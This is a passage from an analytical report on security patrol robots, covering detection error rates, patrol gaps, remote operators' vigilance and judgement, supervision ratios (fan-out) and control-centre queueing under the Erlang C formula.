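Researchers do publish some of these figures for their prototypes. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small patrol robot that uses a vision-language model, a type of AI model that connects pictures with text, to write a caption for each camera image. A large language model then reads the caption and a summary of which parts of the image stood out, and labels the scene as hazardous, a conflict or clear. Another program looks for set keywords such as "firearms" or "people fighting" and picks a response, such as a siren or a simulated phone call. The robot can therefore miss a danger that the caption doesn't mention.

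In a laboratory and a 14-metre hallway at New York University, the system was right in 114 of 125 trials, or 91.2%. The task was easy because the anomalies were large printed pictures of bags, hazard signs and blockages that filled most of the robot's view. Sotomi and colleagues don't separate the 11 errors into misses and false alarms.

They do separate them in another test, on 196 images, and the results are worse. The system missed 15 of the 97 images with an anomaly (about 15%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 99 normal images (about 20%). 80% of its alerts were still correct, because about half of the images contained an anomaly. Anomalies are far rarer on the invented night of 2,000 scenes, so the same error rates would produce about 400 false alerts and fewer than two true ones. Less than 0.5% of the alerts would be real, compared with 80% in the test.

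The system also took 2.5 to 25 seconds to classify an image, with an average of 6 seconds. A K5 at top speed travels more than 30 metres in 25 seconds, so the slowest alerts could arrive when the robot's camera was already pointed at something else.

The second prototype, SafeGuard, runs on a two-legged robot, the Unitree G1, and is meant for factories that operate without workers. Its developers, Canh, Viet and colleagues, who work for the company Strike Robotics, describe it in *SafeGuard ASF* (2026). It has to deal with fires, overheating pipes and intruders. To identify intruders, the software combines three conditions: the person is in a restricted zone, is there at a time when nobody should be, and does not match the stored images of authorised staff. These conditions are meant to distinguish a burglar from an employee working late, but the result still depends on the threshold for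 a match. Raising the threshold makes the robot less likely to let through a burglar who resembles an employee, but more likely to challenge people who belong there.

Canh and colleagues report that the robot succeeded in 92% of the fire trials and 88% of both the pipe and the intruder trials, where success meant detecting the problem and responding well. These rates don't fit the 20 trials per scenario that they also report, because with 20 trials every rate would be a multiple of 5%. All the success, partial-success and failure rates would fit 50 trials per scenario, but Canh and colleagues never mention that number. The rates deserve little weight until they explain the discrepancy.

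They also break the response time into phases.

| Phase (seconds) | Fire | Overheating pipe | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Choosing a response | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.72 |
| Sending the alert | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Moving to the place | 8.50 | 6.20 | 5.80 |
| Intervening | 2.50 | 3.40 | 1.80 |
| Total | 12.40 | 11.29 | 8.82 |

The 12.4 seconds that Canh and colleagues give in their conclusion as the average response time is the total for fires alone. The mean of the three totals is 10.8 seconds. The robot spends more than half of the response time getting to the place, and none of that time includes a person reading the alert and deciding what to do.

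The SafeGuard researchers set up these scenarios in a simulated factory, with simulated lighting and hazards. Most of the failures began with a missed detection, when something blocked the view or the light was extreme. The researchers showed only that the physical robot could walk around indoors, avoid obstacles, detect people and shake hands, and they report no success rate for any of these tasks. The SafeGuard figures therefore apply to a simulation, and the researchers list the small number of real-world tests as a limitation.

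### Events that happen where the robot is not

The detection rates given so far cover only scenes the robot looks at. Unlike a fixed camera, which watches one place all the time, a patrolling robot sees each place on its route only briefly. A propped-open door or a hole in a fence will probably still be there on the next round. But a thief who needs only a few minutes may come and go between rounds, and the robot will miss the thief however good its detection software is.

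The best evidence comes from a trial by researchers at the University of California, Davis, for Caltrans, the state's transport department. From March to September 2024, two of Asylon's DroneDogs patrolled a Caltrans equipment yard in San Bernardino at night and at weekends. They were supposed to take turns so that one was nearly always out. Delshad Sisi and Linke (2025) report the average number and length of the patrols and of the gaps between them in *Evaluation of Mobile Robot Teams for Security of Caltrans Equipment Yards*. These averages imply that, about a third of the time, neither robot was on patrol.

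That calculation leaves out the first weeks, when Asylon was still adjusting the routes and two power cuts stopped the patrols for 80 and 56 hours. Gaps of up to ten minutes were normal while one robot took over from the other. A gap of more than half an hour meant a whole patrol was missing, and some gaps lasted hours. Asylon's operators started each patrol by hand. They held the robots back when it rained, but Delshad Sisi and Linke conclude that weather and technical faults cannot explain all the long gaps and that human error played a part.

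One gap spoiled a test. On 22 August 2024, the researchers arranged for a member of the yard's staff to act as an intruder at 9 p.m., but the operators skipped the patrol due to start then. He waited inside the yard for more than 45 minutes before a robot's camera found him. (The operator then took him for an employee, which is an error of judgement and not of detection.)

A fleet also misses events when no robot is on patrol. In the invented example, the fleet with the filter catches 85.5% of the real events it comes across. If no robot were on patrol for a third of the time, and the events were brief and spread evenly through the night, the fleet would come across only two-thirds of them and catch 57% overall. Asylon has probably reduced the gaps since 2024, though gaps caused by rain and power cuts are harder to fix with programming. It told the researchers that it would soon be able to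 launch patrols automatically, and the DroneDog at Citizens Bank now follows programmed routes, according to Security Management.

### What independent tests have found

The Army test and the Caltrans trial are the most detailed public tests of commercial security robots by outsiders. The Army test came closer to measuring misses, because the testers knew exactly where the actors were. Asylon, Booz Allen Hamilton, and a joint team from Ghost Robotics and ARES Security took part in the Army test, but Childers and colleagues anonymized the results.

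Company A's robot struggled to detect anyone at the planned distance of 140 metres. At about 70 metres, it detected the actor in only one of four attempts at one exercise, so the testers moved it to about 40 metres. Even there, it consistently detected only one of three actors, who was about 6 ft 2 in (1.88 m) tall. The testers suspected that the software was ignoring people below a certain height.

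"Company B" did much better. Its robot almost always detected people as soon as they came into view, even at 140 metres, but it sometimes lost them when they moved into shadow. Some of "Company C"'s detections appeared on the programmer's computer but not on the screen an operator would use, so they were effectively misses for the operator.

The testers found that the three systems usually had difficulty detecting people who were crouching or partly hidden, and that shadow sometimes caused trouble too. A burglar is likely to be crouching, partly hidden and in shadow. Part of the test also favoured the robots, because the companies' staff knew what the actors were about to do and could aim and zoom the cameras beforehand. Childers and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. Detection software has changed a great deal since 2022, so their results are more useful as a list of conditions to test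 than as a measure of robots on sale today.

The Caltrans trial was longer and more realistic, but it had almost no intruders to detect. In about 3,350 logged patrols over six months, the robots' operators reported 34 events, none of them a real intruder. Thirteen were unsecured gates, ten were fence damage, and most of the others were vehicles or goods that staff had left unsecured. Only three involved a suspicious person: the staged intruder, an employee who had arrived early, and someone outside the fence who stared at the robot and walked away.

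The yard's staff reported no thefts or confirmed break-ins in that time either. The robots may have missed nothing, or there may have been nothing to miss, perhaps because the sight of them kept thieves away. Delshad Sisi and Linke favour deterrence as an explanation but want a longer trial. Asylon's operators drove the robots and watched the video themselves, so the trial did not test automatic detection. The operators also could not see distant people clearly, because the robots sent video at a resolution of 720p.

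Customers have complained about robots they tested, but nobody appears to have published error rates from these trials. San Antonio International Airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024 and decided not to lease it. A spokesperson said that the robot did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution Is Short Circuiting*. Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen* also reports problems with the camera's focus and the live video, either of which could cause the robot to miss incidents.

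### How often Asylon's robots find something

Asylon's figures suggest roughly one reported security incident for every 54 missions. Its co-founder Brent McLaughlin told Security Management that the company had reported and responded to more than 6,000 incidents, and *Take Security Operations Automation from Novelty to Operational Reality* (Crowley, 2026), a post on the company's blog, puts the number of completed missions at more than 325,000. The estimate is crude because it combines rounded figures from two separate statements, and the missions include drone flights as well as ground patrols.

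Asylon's totals for 2024 are more comparable because they cover the same year. The company counted 100,287 missions and 2,277 events that a person verified and reported to a client, or about one event for every 44 missions. The Caltrans trial produced about one for every 98 patrols. At the yard's weekday average of about 15 patrols a night, a rate of one in 54 would mean a reported event every three or four nights.

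These events may include few crimes. At the Caltrans yard, two-thirds of them involved gates and fences. The count also depends on which events the operators report. In the first 90 days there, Asylon's staff did not contact the yard about recurring problems, such as the same gates being left unlocked, until the researchers told them to report every one. Asylon's totals also leave out alerts that its analysts dismissed and events that nobody noticed.

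## How well do remote operators judge what the robot shows them?

An alert that gets past the software is useful only if a person recognises what it shows. Some operators watch the robots' video continuously, as Asylon's did at the Caltrans yard, and have to notice an event as it happens. People who watch continuously tend to miss events because their attention fades or wanders. Other operators, such as Cobalt's event analysts, start watching only after an alert and have to work out what is happening without having seen what led up to it. They are more likely to misread the scene or take too long to understand it.

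### Watching the video continuously

*Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) reports an experiment in which 42 full-time CCTV operators and 31 novices watched a 90-minute video and tried to spot four types of behaviour. They detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Donald's doctoral thesis on the same experiment, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance* (2011), reports that all the target behaviours were visible, so poor pictures don't explain the misses.

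The novices detected less as time went on, and so did the 13 generalists, who did surveillance as control-room operators. The other 29 operators, who specialised in surveillance, performed steadily for an hour and then improved. Practice may explain the difference, but the specialists may also have had better training or stronger motivation.

Donald and Donald (2015) studied how 73 participants behaved while watching CCTV in *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*. Almost a quarter showed signs of disengaging within the first 30 minutes, while a third never did. Most shifted between being engaged and disengaged, and disengagement was associated with lower detection rates. A supervisor therefore can't assume that all operators start to lose focus at the same point in a shift.

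Psychologists have found that watching a quiet screen is demanding and often stressful, even though it looks easy. Grier and colleagues (2003) argue that performance drops because the task drains the mental resources it requires, not because people become drowsy. If they are right, rest would help operators more than a screen with more activity on it.

The CCTV experiment lasted 90 minutes rather than a whole shift, and its participants knew they had to look for particular behaviours. Both differences from a night with a security robot could affect the result. The Caltrans trial had only one intruder, a staged one whom the operator took for an employee, and one case is too few to give a detection rate. There is therefore no good field measurement to compare with the experiment's 50%.

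A patrolling robot may also be harder to watch than a fixed camera. Movement helps an intruder stand out in a fixed camera's picture, but the whole picture changes when a robot drives along a corridor. Howard, Troscianko and colleagues report in *Searching for threat* that performance in CCTV monitoring depends heavily on the number and complexity of the screens. This matters more when one operator monitors many robots.

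### Where the 20-minute claim comes from

Security companies often claim that a guard's attention collapses after about 20 minutes of watching screens. *Surveillance is fun* (2005), an article on Military.com about a start-up selling more engaging displays, calls this a "rule of thumb" for someone watching six to eight screens. The IAHSS Foundation's *Physical and Psychological Limitations*, written for hospital security staff, credits the figure to "Rhodes". *The Human Ceiling*, from the software vendor Ambient.ai, credits it to 1948 work by the psychologist Norman Mackworth and to a 1999 publication from the US National Institute of Justice and Sandia National Laboratories.

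British radar observers on anti-submarine patrol in the Second World War missed more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on. Mackworth reproduced the problem by having people watch a hand move round a dial and report its occasional jumps. His work did not involve security cameras. The 1999 publication is a handbook on security technology for schools, so any measurements behind its figure must come from another source.

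Research only partly supports the claim that a CCTV operator becomes useless after 20 minutes. According to the US National Academies, performance in spotting simple signals typically declines steeply within the first 15 to 30 minutes. But that decline does not establish that CCTV operators become useless, and the 42 operators whom Donald and colleagues tested showed no overall decline in 90 minutes.

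The claim also distracts from a larger problem in that experiment, which was how much people missed overall. A control centre that changed its operators every 20 minutes could still miss many events, because rested people fail to notice them too.

### Joining an event in the middle

An operator who steps in only when an alert arrives must quickly build situation awareness, which means understanding what is happening around the robot and what is likely to happen next. The operator doesn't have to watch one picture attentively for hours. *Human Factors in Security*, by Speed, Woo and colleagues, describes three levels of this awareness for people who monitor alarms at guarded sites. The operator notices an alarm, then understands the state of the whole site, then anticipates what will happen next.

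Operators can make mistakes at each level. They may overlook an alarm, or see a group of alarms and wrongly assume they are all false. They may recognise an attack but misjudge how fast it is moving, and send guards to the wrong place.

Speed and colleagues at Sandia asked experts in the job what an operator needs to know, and arrived at 12 critical decisions and 63 pieces of information. The experts particularly wanted the location of each alarm and the type of sensor that raised it. The researchers concluded that the experts were really trying to find out whether the alarms formed a path from the perimeter towards something valuable. An intruder with a target is likely to head for it, whereas wind and rain set off alarms in random places and animals wander.

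An operator who joins the event at the propped door sees only the end of such a path. The person in the corridor may look the same whether he came in through reception or over the fence. To tell which, the operator needs to know which other sensors went off, where and how long ago, and the robot's close-up doesn't show any of that.

Jones (2020), who runs a remote monitoring company, describes the same difficulty from the control room. The operator has to work out what moved and what caused it, with nobody on site to provide more detail. A loudspeaker on the robot helps because the operator can question the person it has found, though somebody may still have to check the answer, as with Cobalt's electrician.

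### Dismissing real alerts and trusting wrong labels

Operators who have seen hundreds of false alerts may start to dismiss new ones almost automatically. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, because it depends on how rare real targets are. Speed and colleagues tested it with student interns, who searched 1,000 pictures for a perfect letter T among Ls and misshapen Ts. The session took about two and a half hours, with two short breaks. In one group, only the last picture contained a perfect T, and 1 of the 13 interns found it.

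The sample had only 13 people, so the true detection rate could plausibly be as high as 36%. Tiredness may also have lowered detection, since the only target came at the end of the session. The Sandia team later reported that detection of the last target across the four groups did not follow the pattern they had expected. Searching for letters is also very different from judging whether a person belongs in a building.

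In a follow-up closer to security work, *Characterizing Human Performance* (2021), Speed, Wheeler and colleagues showed 12 people alarms from a simulated perimeter, some caused by attackers and the rest by birds, other animals or weather. The attackers were too easy to identify for the experiment to give a realistic miss rate. Participants were still more inclined to answer "no threat" when threats were rare. The team had wanted to test security professionals but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff.

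An operator can also make the opposite mistake and trust the software too much. If software that is usually right labels a contractor an intruder, the operator may look for signs of an intruder and ignore the contractor's badge. Similarly, an "employee" label could make a burglar look harmless. A wrong label can cause serious harm if others act on it, as in the 2025 Baltimore County school case, in which police handcuffed a student after software mistook a crisp packet for a gun.

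The Sandia experiments can't measure over-reliance on machine labels, because the participants had none to accept or reject. A suitable test would give operators the same alerts with a correct label, a wrong label or no label, and count how often the wrong label changed their answer. Security-robot companies could run such a test with recordings they already have, but none appears to have published one.

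At Cobalt, over-reliance could also affect later alerts. Cobalt Robotics' *Robot Specialists* (2018) explains that a robot sometimes prompts a specialist to confirm a label, such as whether a photo contains a person. The answers help train models for that client and building, so a specialist who accepts a wrong label out of habit may train the software to repeat the mistake.

### When operators step in, and where they look

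Operators must also decide when a robot needs help and divide their attention between robots. Two studies from 2026 cover these tasks. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced) to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They could step in once in each tunnel by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered.

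Novices intervened earliest, often because the robot had stopped or come close to a wall. People with more experience waited longer because they knew that it sometimes freed itself, and their interventions helped it more. After a novice helped, the robot did not cover significantly more area than it did alone, yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and about 4.2 for the intermediates.

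In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made only one real mistake, late in the mission, when it chose a tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one. Few participants noticed, because the robot didn't stop and its poor decision looked like normal driving. An operator could similarly miss a security robot's mistake if it turned away from a suspicious person.

These results are more relevant to Cobalt's pilots, who free stuck robots, than to its event analysts. The participants didn't have to judge a stranger's intentions, and they watched each tunnel mission from the start. Stepping in early may also be the right choice for security alerts, because a delay can let a thief escape. The differences between the groups are less certain than the published statistics suggest, because Jiang and colleagues seem to have treated the 108 interventions as independent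 even though each participant made four. Eight participants also gave no usable confidence ratings.

In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) studied how people's gaze moved between two robots' video feeds. Attune is a tool that tracks an operator's eyes, then replays moments when the gaze shifted and asks the operator to explain the shifts. Twelve people without experience of such work each watched eight minutes of recorded video, with three camera views per robot. The robots did tasks in a kitchen or living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person.

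Zhou and colleagues counted how often each activity drew a viewer's gaze from one robot to the other, and compared this with how much of the time the activity took up. Precise gripper movements and actions with a clear purpose drew more looks relative to their duration, while driving and standing idle drew fewer. Participants who had watched the same type of scene agreed fairly well on which actions drew their attention, but there was much less agreement across different scenes.

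If security operators behave similarly, the more active robot could draw their attention away from the one they need to watch. A patrol robot spends most of its time driving or standing still, and an intruder may be in the background of a dull picture. This remains a hypothesis because the study's videos contained no break-ins and there was no correct place to look. Participants also had to talk aloud to stay engaged, which may have changed where they looked. Zhou and colleagues didn't test operators who start watching only after an alert.

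### What operators add to the 2,000-scene example

In the invented fleet, an average of 1.71 of the night's two real events reach the operators after detection and filtering. If operators recognise 90% of the real events that reach them, the whole chain catches about 77% of real events (90% × 95% × 90%).

| Stage | Real events lost per year | Real events left |
|---|---|---|
| Robots encounter the events | – | 730 |
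| Detection software raises an alert | 73 | 657 |
| Filter passes the alert on | 33 | 624 |
| Operator recognises the event | 62 | 562 |

Each stage succeeds at least 90% of the time, but together the stages miss 168 real events a year. If no robot were on patrol a third of the time, as at the Caltrans yard, the service would catch only about 51% of all brief events on the site.

The 90% recognition rate for operators is an assumption, and the filter may change it. The filter raises the share of alerts that are real from 4% to 30%, which may make operators less inclined to dismiss what they see. If they recognised 90% of real events with or without the filter, adding it would lower the share of real events the whole chain catches from 81% to 77%. But if the 40 false alerts a night without the filter pushed their rate below 85.5%, and it stayed at 90% with the filter, the chain would catch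 more real events with the filter. To justify its filter, a company would therefore have to measure how well its operators recognise real events, as well as how well the software performs.

Operators can also confirm false alerts. If they confirmed one in ten of the four that pass the filter each night, they would send someone out unnecessarily about 146 times a year across the fleet. Jones points out that an operator's judgement can determine how much police or guard time an incident takes.

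### Cobalt's "fresh set of human eyes"

Cobalt Robotics argues in its client guide that its robots never get tired or bored, and that they bring in "a fresh set of human eyes" when they detect something unusual. The argument is partly convincing on fatigue, because a robot's software checks the hundredth empty corridor as carefully as the first, and the specialist does not have to watch it.

The specialist can still tire. Jones describes the work as tiring even when nothing happens, because the operator has to stay ready to focus fully at any moment. How fresh the specialist is depends on how long they have been on shift and how many alerts have already come in, and Cobalt Robotics gives neither figure in the guide.

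The argument leaves out context, which a fresh observer may have less of. A guard who passed the door at ten o'clock knows that it was shut then, and may have met the electrician on an earlier visit. Cobalt Robotics claimed in 2018 that a specialist "quickly gains situational awareness", but published no times or error rates to support this. The company also assigns each specialist to several sites, which it says makes the job more interesting. That may reduce boredom, but it also means the specialist has more buildings to know.

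The robot records much of the missing context. Cobalt keeps up to 30 days of patrol video, so an earlier picture of the same door may exist. That picture helps with a live alert only if the specialist's screen shows it without a search through the recordings.

### What helps operators judge better

A replay of the seconds before an alert could show operators what they missed by joining an event late. The second Sandia experiment gave participants five seconds of video from before and after each alarm, and a live view. Since everyone had the replay and the attackers were easy to spot, the experiment can't show how much the replay helped. In the Attune study, a replay that began five seconds before each shift of gaze helped some participants recall why they had looked away, but one of them wondered whether it made them "fake remember". Managers who use replays to review an operator's decision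 should expect some explanations that the operator made up afterwards but sincerely believes.

Five seconds of video may show which way a person entered the frame, but not that the door was shut on the robot's previous round. Operators would also benefit from the last picture of the same place and a short list of recent alarms nearby. Simply adding more to the screen could overload them, however. When several alarms came in quickly on the Sandia team's system, the menus operators had to complete for each one overwhelmed even its developer.

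Site knowledge helps operators answer questions that they can't answer from a picture. Cobalt's specialists log which employees, vendors and cleaners are in a building after hours, and the next specialist could check that record to see who normally comes in at night. A client can add the names of contractors due that evening, with a phone number for someone who can confirm them. At the Caltrans yard, such a list might have prompted the operator to question the supposed employee.

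Training should cover errors of judgement as well as the robot's controls. In 2018, Cobalt hired people from hospitality, food services and applied mathematics, none with experience of robots. It looked for empathy and customer-service experience, which help when questioning someone who may well be an employee. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) recommend teaching people who review recorded footage about biases in decision-making and about change blindness, the failure to notice a difference between two views. They report that people who have learned about these problems are less susceptible to them. Robot operators also need to notice such differences when they compare tonight's view of a doorway with last night's. The novices in the tunnel study also show why a company shouldn't rely on trainees' confidence to decide when they are ready to work alone.

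Planted test events could check this directly, though they may not improve attention. Donald inserted images into the CCTV video for two of her three groups, and one of those groups saw images closely related to the target behaviours. She found signs of better alertness, but no statistically significant rise in detection.

A company can still measure what operators miss by mixing staged alerts with real ones, without telling the operators which are which, and recording how many they recognise and how long they take. In the invented fleet without a filter, three staged alerts a night would raise the share of alerts that deserve a response from 4% to about 11%, which might make operators less ready to dismiss them. Some of the staged intruders would have to give a plausible excuse, because easy cases would make the operators look better than they are, as they did at Sandia. A supervisor would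 also have to stop each test before anyone called the police.

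## How many robots can one operator look after?

The estimates in the last two sections assume that an operator is free to open each alert when it arrives. That depends partly on the supervision ratio, the number of robots one operator is responsible for at a time. The ratio also largely determines whether a security robot costs less than a guard. Cobalt Robotics says in its client guide that most sites have very little activity that requires an intervention, so it can assign one specialist to several sites and robots.

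Staffing one operator's desk round the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, more than four full-time jobs. If every robot had its own operator, the client would pay for all those hours as well as for the robot. If, for illustration, an operator costs $30 an hour, an operator with one robot adds $30 to the cost of each hour a robot patrols. With 5 robots the operator adds $6, with 12.5 robots $2.40, and with 25 robots $1.20. Most of the saving therefore comes from the first few robots, and going from 12.5 to 25 robots per operator saves only another $1.20.

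In 2017, Travis Deyle estimated that Cobalt's service would cost one-fifth to one-third as much as a traditional one, which gives a rough idea of how many robots each operator would have to cover. If an operator costs as much per hour as a guard, a service at one-fifth of the price needs more than five robots per operator, because at exactly five the operator's pay would use up all the revenue and leave nothing for the robots. At one-third of the price, it needs more than three. These minimums follow from a sales estimate, and Cobalt's actual ratios may have been very different.

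### What companies disclose

Cobalt Robotics does not say how many robots it means by "several". A single ratio might be misleading, because the company divides the work between pilots and event analysts. If each pilot and each analyst looked after 20 robots, Cobalt could advertise a ratio of 1 to 20 while employing one person for every 10 robots.

Knightscope describes its remote operators' backgrounds in the military, the police and private security, but neither it nor Asylon appears to publish how many robots each operator supervises. Asylon's other figures allow a rough estimate of workload. Its centre has about 30 analysts, who could staff about seven desks around the clock if each worked 40 hours a week. The company counted 100,287 missions in 2024, or about 275 a day, which is one for each desk every 37 minutes. The staffing and mission figures may come from different dates, and missions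 probably bunch at night, which would make those hours busier than the average. The operator in Bogotá who looks after one robot dog in Atlanta also watches more than 30 fixed cameras, so counting only robots can understate the work.

Driverless-car companies have had to disclose more because legislators asked. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, though some of the cars will be parked or charging at any moment. The agents answer questions that a car sends when its software is uncertain, rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice.

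*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven driverless-car companies it questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo's other figures give only an upper limit on the time agents spend per ride. Seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars provide more than 400,000 rides, so agents can spend at most about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride on average, and the true figure could be a small fraction of that.

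*Optimized Human-Robot Co-Dispatch Planning for Petro-Site Surveillance under Varying Criticalities* (Khatim and Arief, 2026) presents a model that chooses where to put control centres and how many people and robots to base at each. The model assumes that one operator can look after 3 robots with present technology, 5 in the near future and 10 once the technology is mature, but the study did not measure these ratios. Khatim and Arief ran the model on a real map of Saudi oil sites with synthetic costs and demand. Raising the ratio from 3 robots per operator to 10 cut the modelled total cost by 27%.

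That saving does not measure the effect of a looser ratio alone, because the 1-to-10 scenario also made robots 20% cheaper and let them do more of the work at each site. Those two changes probably produced most of the saving, since the model never came near either scenario's ratio. In the 1-to-3 scenario, 207 robots required at least 69 people, but the model assigned 149 because a separate rule fixed how much of each site's coverage people had to provide. In the 1-to-10 scenario, it assigned 98 people to 256 robots, or 2.6 robots per person. Khatim and Arief acknowledge that a fixed ratio leaves out operators' workload and their trust in the robots.

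### Estimating the limit from one robot

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time an operator spends on the robot at each intervention. The share of an operator's time that one robot takes up is IE / (IE + NT), and fan-out is the inverse:

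fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose a patrol robot works alone for 47 minutes, then sends an alert that takes the operator 3 minutes to deal with. The robot takes up 3 minutes in every 50, or 6% of the operator's time, so the fan-out (the number of robots one operator can look after) is 50 / 3, or about 16.7. A robot that someone drives by remote control spends almost no time working alone, so its fan-out is close to one.

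Researchers can also measure fan-out directly. One method is to add robots until the team's results stop improving. Another is to give a person more robots than anyone could manage and count how many are working acceptably at any moment. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood set out a version based on how long a robot stays active. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use neglect tolerance to find the largest team a person can manage and to predict how well it will perform.

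A higher fan-out can come with worse security. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect tolerance, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A security company could likewise raise its fan-out by making its robots patrol less or by setting a stricter threshold for alerts. Either change would reduce the operator's work but cause more misses. These misses are hard to notice because, unlike a robot that gets stuck, one that drives past an intruder without raising an alert appears to need no attention.

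The main criticism of the formula is that it leaves out waiting time. It is accurate only if each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with another. In practice, two robots will sometimes need help at once, and one has to wait. Later versions of the model add this waiting time, along with the time an operator needs to switch to another robot and work out the situation. If working out the situation adds one minute to each 3-minute alert in the example, the fan-out falls from 16.7 to 12.75.

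Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. They also found that neglect tolerance depends on the person, since operators who don't trust a robot step in sooner. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, build this into a new model that separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator believes it can. The robot's ability limits what the team can achieve, and the operator's judgement helps determine how close the team gets to that limit. In their experiment, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. This can happen when operators step in unnecessarily, as the novices in the tunnel study did when the robot would have freed itself.

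### The control centre as a queue

Waiting is easier to calculate for a whole control centre than for one operator. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, note that queueing theory has become a popular way to model an operator who serves several vehicles. For a room of operators, the standard tool is the Erlang C formula, which A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. It gives the probability that a new alert will wait because every operator is busy.

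The formula needs the number of operators on duty, c, and the workload, a, which is the number of alerts per minute multiplied by the average minutes each one takes. Then

P(wait) = T / (S + T)

where T = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

If s is the average handling time, the mean wait across all alerts is P(wait) × s / (c − a). The share of alerts that wait longer than a time t is P(wait) × e^(−(c − a)t/s). These results hold when alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, handling times vary randomly following an exponential distribution, and any free operator can take the next alert in line. If a reaches c, the queue grows without limit.

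In a hypothetical control centre, 8 operators look after 100 robots. Each robot sends an average of 1.2 alerts an hour, and each alert takes 3 minutes to handle. Together the robots send 2 alerts a minute, which keeps six of the eight operators busy on average. Under the Erlang C formula, about 36% of alerts have to wait for an operator, and 13% wait more than 90 seconds. The mean wait across all alerts is 32 seconds.

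If the robots send 25% more alerts, perhaps because the nights have become windier, the mean wait rises ninefold. This happens even though the workload rises only to 7.5, which is still below the operators' capacity of 8.

| Alerts an hour | Operators | Alerts that wait | Mean wait | Waits over 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 8 | 36% | 32 s | 13% |
| 150 | 8 | 81% | 4 min 51 s | 63% |
| 150 | 9 | 51% | 1 min 1 s | 24% |
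| 150 | 10 | 31% | 22 s | 9% |

The delay comes from the loss of spare capacity. With a workload of 6, two operators are free on average and can absorb a small cluster of alerts. With a workload of 7.5, only half an operator is free on average, so operators may still be working through a cluster from early in the evening an hour later. With a fan-out of 16.7, eight operators would have 133 robots. The robots in that calculation also send 1.2 alerts an hour, so a would be 8 and the queue would never stop growing. Fan-out is therefore the point at which the service breaks down, and a company has to stay well below it.

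Two more operators would solve the problem in the table. At $30 an hour each, they would add 60 cents to each robot's hourly cost, or about $440 a month for a robot that runs all the time. Knightscope charges $650 to $5,500 a month to rent a robot, so the extra cost is enough to tempt a company not to hire them, particularly as clients rarely see how long alerts go unanswered.

The delay depends on the size of the team as well as the supervision ratio, because large teams share the load better than small ones. One operator who receives 15 alerts an hour has the same workload as each member of a team of eight that receives 120. But the lone operator's alerts wait 9 minutes on average, and 66% of them wait more than 90 seconds, because nobody else can take them. Splitting the team of eight into two groups of four, each with its own 50 robots, would raise the mean wait from 32 seconds to 1 minute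 32 seconds. Cobalt offers to reserve a site for specialists whom the client has vetted, which divides the team in the same way unless most of the specialists have clearance for most of the sites.

Long incidents have a similar effect. In Cobalt's story of the weekend door, building security took 45 minutes to arrive. If one of the eight operators had to stay with such an incident throughout, the other seven would handle everything else, and the mean wait would settle at about 1 minute 50 seconds. An average handling time of 3 minutes can include a few incidents that take most of an hour, offset by many 1-minute checks.

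Operators can also shorten the queue by rushing. Srivastava and colleagues use a standard psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence over time and then picks one of two answers. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the chance of being right depends on the square root of the time spent. An operator who is right 90% of the time after 3 minutes would be right about 82% of the time after 90 seconds. Halving the handling time would almost eliminate the queue at 150 alerts an hour and produce excellent recorded response times, but it would also nearly double the error rate. The exact percentages won't carry over to a security desk, where real alerts are much rarer than false ones, but the trade-off between speed and accuracy probably will. A company that reports only response times gives its operators a reason to hurry.

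### Robots that make work for people

Adding robots can slow a service down even if each robot does its job. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated a hospital in which robots helped human porters carry medicines and samples. They based the pattern of requests on 33,079 real ones at the University Medical Center Freiburg. Many earlier simulations counted only the robots' travel, but in this one the porters also had to load and unload the robots, coordinate the trips, help with cleaning and rescue robots in the 2% of missions that failed. These jobs went into the same queue as the porters' own deliveries.

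| Robots | Late or unfinished requests | Urgent requests late or unfinished | Porters' support work (minutes per 100 beds per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.60% | 3.79% | 0 |
| 1 | 6.83% | 4.21% | 29.4 |
| 2 | 6.98% | 4.62% | 56.4 |
| 4 | 7.42% | 5.44% | 100.1 |

Each robot made the service slightly worse, especially for urgent requests, because it had to wait for a porter at several points in its trip, and each porter who helped it was unavailable for other deliveries. The robots' batteries were not the cause.

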